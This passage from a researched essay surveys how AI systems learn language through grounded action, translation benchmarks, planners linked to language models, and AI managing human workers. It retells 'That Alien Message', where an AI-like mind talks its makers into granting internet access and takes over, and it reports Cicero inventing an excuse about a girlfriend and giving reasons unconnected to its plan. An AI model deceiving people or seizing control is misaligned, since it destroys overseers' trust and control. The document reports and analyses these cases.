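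This knowledge is second-hand, however, and it goes out of date. A model trained on last year's text may have learned a price for cement that has since changed. People also write more about some jobs than others, and they leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on private messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because competing companies hold them. So the model has probably been trained on many building regulations, but not on the group chat where someone warned the crew about soft ground by the east gate.

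## Can a system learn language by acting in a world with other speakers?

A warning about soft ground by the east gate only helps someone who knows which gate that is. A worker told to "put it over there" has to see where the speaker is pointing and judge whether "there" means on the pallet or beside it. In grounded learning, a system learns words together with the sights, actions and results they refer to, much as an apprentice learns what a trestle is by fetching the wrong thing and trying again.

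Acting also gives a learner feedback that it would not get from completing sentences. A system that moves a load with a crane can detect where the load lands, and someone may shout if the system has misunderstood an instruction. Researchers therefore had good reason to expect that machines would learn language best by using it.

### Two objects in a room

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to follow instructions in a simulated room. The agent started with almost no knowledge and saw the room through video of 84 by 84 pixels. In the basic task, the room held two objects, and the agent received a one-word instruction that fitted only one of them. The 59 possible words named shapes, colours and patterns, or compared the objects' size or shade. The agent earned 1 point for picking the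 right object and lost 1 for picking the wrong one. If it had picked neither after 300 steps, the episode ended.

With only these points to learn from, the agent learned nothing, even after millions of episodes. A single number at the end gave it little help in working out which of hundreds of movements mattered, or that the word mattered at all. When the researchers also had the agent predict things such as what it would see after its next movement and which instruction words fitted the current view, it learned the vocabulary. Much of its learning came from prediction, which is also central to training language models.

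The agent could then combine words. After learning most pairings of colour and shape, it understood new ones. Once it knew "larger" and "smaller" for some shapes, it applied them almost perfectly to others. It also learned new words faster when it already knew some. Knowing only "ball" and "tv" gave it a clear advantage over an untrained agent, which suggests that much of the early training went into learning to see and move.

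### A million attempts at "go to the red ball"

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much teaching such an agent needs. It replaced the 3D rooms with a flat grid containing doors, keys, balls and boxes in six colours. The agent could see only a 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it. Its instructions came from a restricted command language, like the crane phrases. The language's small grammar had four actions ("go to", "pick up", "open" and "put next to") and allowed about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different instructions.

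The agent earned a reward only when it completed an instruction, and quicker success earned more:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

An agent that took 10 of 50 allowed steps would receive a reward of 0.82. The researchers counted a type of task as learned when the agent succeeded at least 99% of the time.

One of the easier tasks was to go to a named object, such as the red ball, in a single room with other objects. The route was about five moves long. The agent needed between 903,000 and 1,114,000 episodes to learn the task from rewards, and between 148,500 and 193,200 to learn it by copying demonstrations. A hand-written program gave the demonstrations because no person would have had the patience to give so many. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could do the teaching.

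Better designs helped somewhat. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three minor changes to the agent that cut the number of reward episodes it needed by up to a factor of three. On the hardest level, the changes raised the success rate after imitation learning from 77% to 90.4%. These are old methods, and the agents had to learn to see, move and understand all at once, so other systems might need fewer episodes. The counts do show how much training a learner can need when it starts with no knowledge.

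### One child's camera

Children need far fewer examples. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The utterances contain about 225,000 words, as many as a child hears in 12 to 41 days.

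The model had two networks, one that turned each frame into a list of numbers and one that did the same for each utterance. Training made the lists more alike when the frame and utterance came from the same moment and less alike otherwise. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "car" and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time across 22 concepts, where guessing would score 25%. When they shuffled the training data so that words no longer matched what the child was seeing, the score fell to 26.7%. A similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored 66.7%.

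The web-trained model was much better at recognising things outside the child's home, scoring 99.4% on pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, compared with 34.7% for the child's-view model. The child's-view model also confused "hand" with sand, because the people around the child mostly talked about his hands when he was playing in the sand.

This result makes grounded learning look much more practical than BabyAI did, but the task was easier because the model only matched words to pictures and took no actions. It also benefited from the child's behaviour, since he had already turned towards whatever interested him. Vong and colleagues note that still frames probably make verbs harder to learn. That would matter on a building site, because a photograph of a crane raising a beam looks the same as one of a crane lowering it.

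### Codes that machines invent

Another approach, called emergent communication, involves no human speakers. Researchers give several agents a set of meaningless symbols and a task in which they must cooperate to earn a reward, then let them work out a code.

Suppose one agent can see which load is needed and another has to fetch it. The load is red or blue, and it is a pipe or a plank. The first agent can send a message only by switching two lights on or off. Here are two codes they might settle on:

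| Load | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red pipe | off, off | off, off |
| Red plank | off, on | on, on |
| Blue pipe | on, off | off, on |
| Blue plank | on, on | on, off |

In Code A, the first light shows the colour and the second shows the shape. In Code B, the first light shows the shape, but the second is on for red planks and blue pipes, so by itself it shows neither colour nor shape. Both codes earn the full reward. There are 24 ways to match the four messages to the four loads, and in only 8 of them does one light show the colour and the other the shape.

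Code A is still better when something new turns up. With Code A, but not Code B, agents that have never dealt with a blue plank can work out the message from the parts they know.

Codes that give each position in a message its own meaning become a tiny minority as the number of objects grows. With 64 objects that differ in three ways, and messages of three symbols drawn from four, there are about 10⁸⁹ one-to-one codes, and only 82,944 of them are of this kind. Training does not produce codes at random, so the ratio of these numbers is not the probability of getting such a code. But a reward for success alone does not favor these codes.

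Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had two agents play a guessing game with 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style. One agent saw an object. The other had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions and receiving two answers, each one symbol long. Both agents gained 1 point if the final guess was right and lost 10 if it was wrong. The researchers kept a fifth of the objects out of training to test whether the code the agents developed also worked on new objects.

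| Symbols for questions and answers | Correct on familiar objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4, and the answering agent forgets the previous round | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a code word for the whole object. When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answering agent had 12, the questioner put its whole request into the first symbol, and the meaning of an answer depended on the round in which it came. Yet those vocabulary sizes seem to suit a sensible language, since the objects had three properties with twelve possible values in all. Each symbol got a consistent meaning only when the researchers cut the vocabulary again and removed the answering agent's memory. Y then asked about shape and X about colour, and the answer 1 meant "triangle"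 after Y and "blue" after X.

A person could learn that last code from a small phrasebook but could not guess it. The Norwegian and Russian traders could build a pidgin from words that at least one side already knew, whereas these agents began with no words. Two warehouse robots may need only an invented code to avoid each other in an aisle. But a system that has to talk to a carpenter must learn the carpenter's language, and for that it needs data from people. Training it with more copies of itself will not help, because they add no information about that language.

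### Agents that start with language

The leading agents of 2025 and 2026 learn language from text before they learn to act. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays video games by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse, while talking with whoever is instructing it. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) compares the agent with SIMA 1, which learned its language from scratch. SIMA 1's vocabulary was limited to the words people had used to describe the games in its training data, and it could not reply. For SIMA 2, the researchers started with a version of the language model Gemini and trained it further on gameplay.

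SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. It goes to the red house when told to find the one "colored like a ripe tomato", and chops down a tree when shown emoji of an axe and a tree. These abilities must have come mainly from Gemini's earlier training. The doubled success rate is harder to attribute, because SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in more than its language ability.

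Gemini could not play well without the extra training. The smaller model that SIMA 2 is based on completed 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The models may have failed largely because they had trouble with timing and controls, so we can't conclude that they misunderstood the instructions. In another demonstration, Gemini Pro watched the game and gave SIMA 2 written instructions, and together they built a campfire from a diagram. So a system that is bad at acting may still be able to direct one that is good at it. This matters for a system that manages a crew, since the crew already has the physical skills.

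SIMA 2 learned to act from recordings of people playing games. In one arrangement, a "setter" watched the game and gave live instructions to a "solver", who had the controls. Because each instruction came before the action, the data showed what the words had led the solver to do. SIMA 2 seems to have learned most of its vocabulary and grammar from text, and most of its ability to turn words into key presses from recorded play. After training on gameplay, it scored 15% lower on tests of mathematics and 20% lower on tests of science than the original model. Those tests don't measure its grasp of words such as "behind", which acting may have improved.

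Robots running versions of Gemini show a similar division. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) describes a humanoid that Google DeepMind says can carry out the request to "put the watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf". But according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, the developers trained the model specifically for each task in the launch video, using simulations, example videos and people who steered the robots remotely. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) reports that the successor the company announced in November improved dexterity, reliability and safety.

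### What human teachers would cost

A system that learned language only by acting among people would have to learn at their speed. BabyAI's simulated world runs at more than 3,000 steps a second on a laptop, so a million five-step episodes would take about half an hour. A person who took 10 seconds to give each instruction and judge the result would need about 2,800 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

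The table assumes 10 seconds per attempt or demonstration, speech at 150 words a minute and pay of $20 an hour.

| What people supply | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million judged attempts at "go to the red ball" | 2,800 | $56,000 |
| 170,000 demonstrations of the same task | 470 | $9,400 |
| 100 million spoken words, the larger BabyLM allowance | 11,000 | $220,000 |
| 26 trillion spoken words, about as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro read | 2.9 billion | $58 billion |

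A company could easily afford the first three rows, and could save time by having a hundred people teach at once. But the first two rows cover only one kind of command in an almost empty room. Later words would take less training, as Hermann and colleagues found, though nobody has shown that the reduction would be large enough to reach open conversation. If the system learned as efficiently from speech as the BabyLM models did from text, the 100 million words might teach it most of the grammar, but very little law, chemistry or bricklaying. People have already written most of that knowledge down for other reasons, which makes text much cheaper to learn from.

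A popular product could collect conversations from its customers instead of paying teachers, but few customers would put up with a system that was still learning what "red" means. Ride-hailing software avoided this problem because it was useful without knowing any language, but it can't learn words from taps on an "Accept" button.

Developers can also replace the human teachers with models. When the SIMA Team put SIMA 2 into a Viking survival game that it had not trained on, Gemini suggested tasks and scored videos of the attempts. By Gemini's scoring, SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and at all of them after several rounds of practice. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which appeared in October 2026, generates whole worlds with characters who can hold a conversation, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4*. Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind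 Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that the company suggests such worlds could train agents like SIMA, although a scene stays consistent for only two minutes.

These methods make it easy to give a system practice, but Gemini could set and judge the tasks only because it had already learned language, largely from text. A simulated crew also can't teach a system the names a real crew uses. If the workers call the south-facing gate "the east gate", the system will have to learn that from them on the site.

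## Could a capable system without language acquire it late?

A program might learn from drawings, sensors and simulated sites to plan building work better than any manager, yet know no words. Its makers would lose little by leaving language until last if it could learn one in an afternoon, but if that took ten years, it would be limited to sending prices and menus in the meantime. The program could work out a language from whatever it can observe, or engineers could connect it to a model or a person that already has one.

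### A message from the stars

The best-known argument that a very capable mind would need little data to understand strangers is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one star a second, always by a factor of exactly 256. After a month and a half, they have delivered about half a megabyte of data. Scientists notice that the sequence nearly repeats every 32 bits and every 16,384 bits, so they arrange it as a grid. After years of work, they have two leading theories, one of which is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and rules out the other theory.

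Millennia later, people realise that the creatures in the pictures are moving objects around and making signs with their tentacles to try to teach the word "rock". People eventually learn how the creatures think, talk them into providing internet access and take over their world. This takes half a billion years on Earth, which is three days for the creatures.

The people in the story stand for an AI system, and the creatures stand for its makers. Part of the AI's advantage is speed, since it has about 1,900 years to think for every second that passes for its makers. The rest is how efficiently it uses information. Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny fraction of the information in what they see, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

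This efficiency has a limit, because one bit of data cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a learner starts with a million equally likely theories. If each observation eliminates half of the remaining theories, the learner needs 20 observations to find the right one. A learner that eliminates a quarter each time needs 49, and one that eliminates 1% needs 1,375. Efficiency can therefore save a lot of data, but even an ideal learner needs 20 relevant observations.

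### What thinking cannot replace

Yudkowsky accepts that data carry no information about a quantity they don't correlate with. A commenter used this point against the story, arguing that many species could have filmed a falling rock, so the video would reveal little about the psychology of the one that did. The point is even clearer for words, because an apple falls the same way whether people call it an "apple" or, as Tomasz would, a *jabłko*. A system could know all of physics and still have no reason to prefer one name. It needs data in which the word and the fruit appear together, or at least a lot of text about what people do with apples. In the story, the creatures provide such data by pointing at a rock.

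A computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected more broadly in 2023 that observations have to suit the question. Two apples on a webcam fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against the theory that masses attract. To measure that attraction, physicists had to build a special balance with very heavy balls. More of the same footage soon stops helping, since frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Later in the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass came from graphics software whose code contains neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

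This is a good argument against the apple example but a weaker one against the idea that a system could learn a language. People write to inform one another, and a system with internet access would have far more than three frames to learn from, as titotal acknowledges about real systems in general.

Computing power is another limit. The ideal learner in Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, which is about as much data as a 12-letter word. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to get through them all, and each extra bit would double the time. Yudkowsky treats the method as a theoretical upper limit rather than a design, and would bet that no mind will come close to it.

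Another commenter asked for a demonstration that would give a limited version of the method a few frames and show what it deduced. Yudkowsky replied that anyone with an AI capable of this would either have already made it safe or be as good as dead. The argument therefore has no direct test, but people can run smaller tests with language models.

### Learning from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could learn to translate it using a linguist's 500-page grammar. The paper scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters they shared with a correct answer. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials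 scored 51.6 and 57.0.

This looks like a small version of Yudkowsky's story, since a model can get through such a book in minutes while a person needs weeks. But the test had only 50 short, easy sentences to translate in each direction. The grammar book contains more than 1,000 Kalamang sentences with English translations, so a model could do well by imitating those without using the explanations.

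Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book. They used a similar score that also accounts for word order.

| Material given to the model | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations without the example sentences | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
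| Example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five relevant examples for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book. For translation into Kalamang, a few hundred words of well-chosen examples worked better than the entire book. The explanations alone were better than no material, but Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the material. They concluded that the explanations added no significant benefit beyond the extra words they contained.

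Models can learn from explanations in easier cases. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) disguised French and Latin with ciphers that replaced the letters but left the grammar intact. In one of the resulting languages, "horse" is *jeugzorc*, and the plural is *jeugzorvàt*, just as French *cheval* becomes *chevaux*. GPT-4o-mini had to produce exactly the right form. With a dictionary alone, it never formed the right plural of a noun. It got 15% right when it was also given example phrases from a written grammar, and 66% when it was given the full excerpts, including the explanations. But it got only 3% right when it also had to put an adjective in the feminine plural, and 0% on clauses like "the crosses that we chose".

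Further training on worked solutions raised the model's average score on the French-based languages to about 88%. The model still got less than 1% right on the Latin-based languages, which the researchers had left out of that training. It had become good at using explanations of French-like grammar, but not grammar books in general.

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on pairs of invented languages. They gave it a complete set of rules and asked it to use them to translate a sentence. It was nearly perfect with the smallest rule sets and the shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules approached the several thousand that a human language would need. Different word orders hardly affected its accuracy. Its typical mistakes were choosing the wrong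 word, making one up or leaving one untranslated.

Training can also improve the general skill of using reference materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate 11 little-used languages with the help of dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar extracts, rewarding it for translations close to the correct ones. On five unrelated languages, its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of a copy trained to reproduce the correct translations fell to 0.09. The rewarded model translated a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold". When it was trained and tested without reference materials, it wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound".

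Šnajdr and colleagues also removed one kind of material at a time. Without the dictionary, the score for translating into Kalamang fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and without the example sentences it fell to 0.27. Without the grammar extracts, it fell only to 0.33.

All these models had already learned English, and most had learned many other languages. When the Kalamang dictionary translates a word as "dog", the model can connect that word to the many facts it has already learned about dogs. A system without language could not read the dictionary's definitions or the grammar. These experiments therefore measure how fast a model learns another language, and can't show how fast a system without language would learn its first.

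### Translation without a dictionary

A system could in principle learn to translate between two languages without a dictionary or any translated sentences. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when this should be possible. They hope to understand sperm whales, whose communication no one has translated.

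Their example uses three Welsh sentences (*bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*) and four English ones ("sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea"). *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, so it means "sharks", the only noun repeated within an English sentence. *Eog* then means "salmon", which sharks eat, and *bennog* means "herring", which salmon eat.

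The general method is to consider every possible translator and choose the one whose output is most plausible. Plausibility comes from a model of the language the learner already knows, which would rate a calf nursing from its mother as far likelier than a calf nursing from its father. In a simplified world of things and relations between them, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

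log n ÷ (α² × d) + (1 ÷ α) × √(r × log n ÷ m)

Here n is the number of things the known language has names for, r is the number the unknown language has names for, and m is the number of sentences observed. The average number of relations per thing is d, and α, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, measures how far the two languages agree about which relations hold.

The second part shrinks towards zero as the number of sentences grows, but the first part doesn't depend on that number. If two fish eat the same things and have the same predators, a listener can't tell which name belongs to which, however many sentences they hear. A richer language helps because it contains more information about each thing. If the agreement α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first part the same.

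The theorem limits how much data a learner needs but not how much computing. In one experiment, the program had to match 9 things to 10 possible names, which can be done in 3,628,800 ways. Matching 1,000 things to 1,000 names can be done in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, so a practical system would need shortcuts that the proof does not provide.

Human decipherers have also relied on a language they knew. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and Greece, in 1952 without a bilingual text. Some of the words were the names of Cretan towns, and the language turned out to be an early form of Greek, both of which helped him greatly.

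### Starting with no language

A planner without language has no text to judge whether a translation is plausible, but it has a model of the world. It might look for a matching between English words and its own concepts that makes most English sentences describe likely events. A good matching would make "the crane lifted the beam" likely and "the beam lifted the crane" unlikely. This is a guess about how the theory could extend to such a system. The method would work only if the planner's concepts divided up the world roughly as English does, and much of what people write is about marriages, grudges and mortgages, which a site planner might have no concepts for.

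Language models provide the best evidence on learning a first language, because they all start without one. The BabyLM contest showed that they need little text to learn grammar and far more for everything else. DeepSeek reported training V3, an earlier model than the one described above, on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months with 2,048 chips. Hermann's simulated agent learned new words faster once it could see and move, so a planner that already understood objects and actions might also need less text.

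A system that starts learning language late might struggle with it, as Chelsea did. She first had access to language at 32, and learned many words but little grammar. Her difficulty might not apply to machines, because the human brain may have a period in childhood when it learns language best, and engineers could add a new network to a machine. But if they had to retrain the planner itself, they might damage what it already did well. This happened in a small way to SIMA 2, whose science scores fell when it was trained on games.

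Judging by these figures, a capable system without language would probably need months to acquire it, given plenty of text and computing power and engineers who know how to train on text. Yudkowsky's figure of a few days would require a mind that learned far more from each sentence than any present model does, and no experiment shows how much more is possible.

### A planner with a borrowed voice

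Engineers can connect a planner to a system that already uses language, rather than wait for the planner to learn it. Meta did this in 2022 with Cicero, which played Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and then reveal them all at once. An army usually needs another army's support to advance, and players can break their promises.

A planner can play the silent version of the game without any language. Another Meta system, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament of that kind with 62 people, and two versions of it had higher average scores than everybody who played more than two games. In the full game, a player who says nothing gets few allies. Meta's paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), describes how Cicero handled each turn:

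1. A network trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner looks for orders that would improve each player's prospects without straying too far from how people play.
3. The planner passes an "intent" to the language model. It lists the orders Cicero expects to give and those it wants the other player to give.
4. The language model writes several possible messages to fit the intent, the board and the conversation.
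5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would give away too much.
6. When the other player answers, the planner uses the answer to update its predictions.

If the intent is for a German army to enter Denmark and an English fleet to enter the North Sea, for example, Cicero, playing England, might offer to stay out of Denmark in return for freedom to act at sea. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and was first trained on internet text. To teach it how words relate to orders, the researchers used another model to label messages from about 40,000 human games with the orders they implied.

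Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who were not told which games included an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

The planner probably accounts for much of Cicero's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another two dozen games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was worse at persuading and deceiving. Its pretrained language model let it negotiate and coordinate with allies, but didn't make it an especially good negotiator.

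### Connecting eyes to words

Cicero's planner gave its language model a short list of orders. V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model trained without language, gives a language model much more information. It converts a clip into a long series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what is happening in each part of the picture. A small added network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the user's question.

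Assran and colleagues trained this combination on up to 88.5 million examples pairing images or videos with text. With a language model of 8 billion parameters, it correctly answered 84.0% of the questions on PerceptionTest, which covers memory, physics and cause and effect in short videos. It scored 76.9% on TempCompass, which covers features such as the speed, direction and order of events. These were the best results at the time for models of that size.

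A harder test, MVP, uses pairs of nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers, and a model must answer correctly for both videos. V-JEPA 2 scored 44.5%. Guessing would score 25%, and people score about 93%. The model could describe a scene fairly well but often missed the detail that changed the answer.

These results are good evidence that a network trained without words can acquire language afterwards, though many researchers had expected a video model to need text during its own training to work well with a language model. But the version with language answers questions about videos and does not control a robot. The version that moves robot arms takes its goals as pictures, so people can't ask it to explain its actions.

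### What gets lost at the join

A planner may not pass the reasons for its plan to the language model that has to explain it. Suppose our site planner simulates the next month 10,000 times, finds that pouring the north wall first usually saves two days, and passes on only "north wall first". When the carpenter asks why, the language model can draw on many reasons for pouring walls in a certain order, and it may give a sensible one that had nothing to do with the decision. The carpenter could then disprove that reason without showing that the plan is wrong.

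Information also gets lost in the other direction, because the planner can use only what its variables represent. The carpenter says that his new bracing will let the crew strip the formwork a day early, and the language model understands him. But if the planner has no variable for the type of bracing, the model can't pass the idea on.

Cicero had both problems, which Meta's researchers describe as limitations. Its intents contained only orders, so the planner could not control when the language model asked a question, explained a move or revealed a secret. The planner also accounted only for a message's effect on the current turn, not its effect on relationships with other players in later turns.

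The language model could also generate messages with no basis in the plan. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This is funny in a board game, but an AI site manager that made up an excuse for a missing safety inspection could get somebody killed. Filters catch messages that contradict the plan more easily than they catch messages on subjects the plan doesn't cover.

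Engineers can let more information pass between the system and its language model by sending vectors instead of lists, as V-JEPA 2 does, or by training the planner and the language model together. Both methods need many examples that pair words with what the system perceives or plans to do. Cicero's makers had years of recorded games. A construction company would probably have plenty of schedules and emails, but few records linking each conversation to the plan behind it.

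### Interpreters and copied brains

People could supply the language instead. An interpreter would read the planner's output on a screen, explain it to the crew and enter their answers. If a system directed a million workers and each needed ten minutes of real conversation a day, the work would take about 167,000 hours a day, or some 21,000 interpreters on eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, the interpreters would cost $3.33 per worker per day, a small addition to a day's wages.

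Interpreters would therefore be affordable wherever the planner's advice was worth more than a few dollars per worker. Recruiting them would be slower, because they would have to know both the trade and the planner's display. They could not explain reasons the display didn't show, so they would lose the same information a language model would. But a human interpreter who doesn't know why the north wall comes first can say so, and can tell the engineers that the planner needs a variable for bracing.

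Brain emulation would avoid the need to add language later. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate it, and the simulation would have whatever languages the person had. A copy of Tomasz would know Polish and his unidiomatic Norwegian from the start, along with the reasons behind them. But making the copy would be difficult. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each connection behaves.

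### How long the delay would be

The table gives rough estimates of the time between having a capable system without language and having one that can talk, assuming plenty of text and computing power.

| Source of language | If language models exist | If nobody has built one |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns from text | Months | Months, plus the time needed to discover a method that works |
| A separate language model | Weeks for a simple connection, perhaps a year or more for one that conveys reasons | The time needed to build a language model, plus the same engineering |
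| Human interpreters | Weeks for a few sites, longer for an economy | The same |
| Brain emulation | None once the emulation runs | None once the emulation runs |

The uncertain part is how long it would take to discover a method. Researchers worked on machine language for more than half a century before models could converse on almost any subject, and they spent much of that time waiting for faster computers and more text. A capable system might shorten the search by designing learning algorithms itself, even if it could present them only as code and test results. Its makers could hire interpreters in the meantime, so a long delay would limit the system's conversations but not prevent them.

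Anyone who builds a powerful planner without language today can connect it to an existing language model and have it producing fluent text within weeks. It takes longer to make that text accurately reflect what the planner has computed, and to relay the carpenter's objection back to the planner.

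## How well do language-using systems direct human workers?

Unlike that planner, most AI systems today can discuss bracing with the carpenter in any major language, but they may not have a sound plan behind what they tell him. Employers and researchers have tried such systems in various parts of a manager's job, from interviewing applicants to running a whole shop. The systems have done best at work that consists of one conversation at a time.

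### Job interviews by a voice AI

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a recruitment firm that used a voice AI to interview some of its applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, describes the design. The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Each eligible applicant was randomly assigned a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the first two groups. Human recruiters judged the applicants and made the hiring decisions, regardless of who conducted the interview.

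In the August 2025 version of the paper, applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. If 50 out of 1,000 applicants with a human interviewer started work and 40 were still there a month later, then 59 would start with the AI interviewer and 47 would still be there. About 80% of starters stay in both cases, so the AI interviews got more people into jobs without making the average recruit more likely to stay.

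The experiment assigned applicants at random, so the gains can't come from better applicants having preferred the AI. But the AI only conducted the interviews, so the experiment doesn't show whom it would have hired. Interviewing also suits a language model unusually well, because the interviewer gets everything it needs from a single conversation on topics the firm has already chosen, and doesn't need to remember the applicant afterwards. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent interviewer may still ask irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. This is a bigger concern for a firm hiring bricklayers than for one hiring people to answer telephones.

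### Suggested replies for support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a company whose staff answered technical questions by chat. A language model followed each chat and suggested replies, which the employee could send, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the tool to employees at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had just received it with those still waiting. This provides weaker evidence than random assignment would, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first. But the comparison does rule out explanations that would have affected everybody, such as a month of easy questions.

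*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that employees with the tool resolved about 14% more problems per hour. In the final 2025 version of the study, the gain was 15%. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the first version covered 5,179 employees and found that customers' messages became more positive and fewer employees quit. Newer and less skilled employees gained most, while the most skilled gained little.

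One explanation is that the model passes on the methods of the best employees. During a chat, new employees see suggestions that an experienced colleague might have written, while experienced employees have to stop to read suggestions they could have written themselves.

The tool does not help everywhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved the conversations but not the rate at which staff resolved customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. Perhaps fewer of the problems depended on what the employee said, since a better-worded reply cannot recover a lost parcel, for example.

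A manager has to make decisions as well as talk, but in both the hiring and support studies, a person decided what to do with the model's words.

### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, opened Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, to see what happens when the model makes the decisions too. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run the business and manage its two employees. The founders say they want to measure what such agents can do and have no plans for a chain of shops. The project also brings them a lot of publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls it a stunt, though one that may show what ordinary businesses will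 soon be doing.

Luna, an AI store manager, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through email, a telephone line and security cameras. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It also found painters online, briefed them by telephone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna gives the staff tasks through the messaging service Slack and asks them for photographs of the shop.

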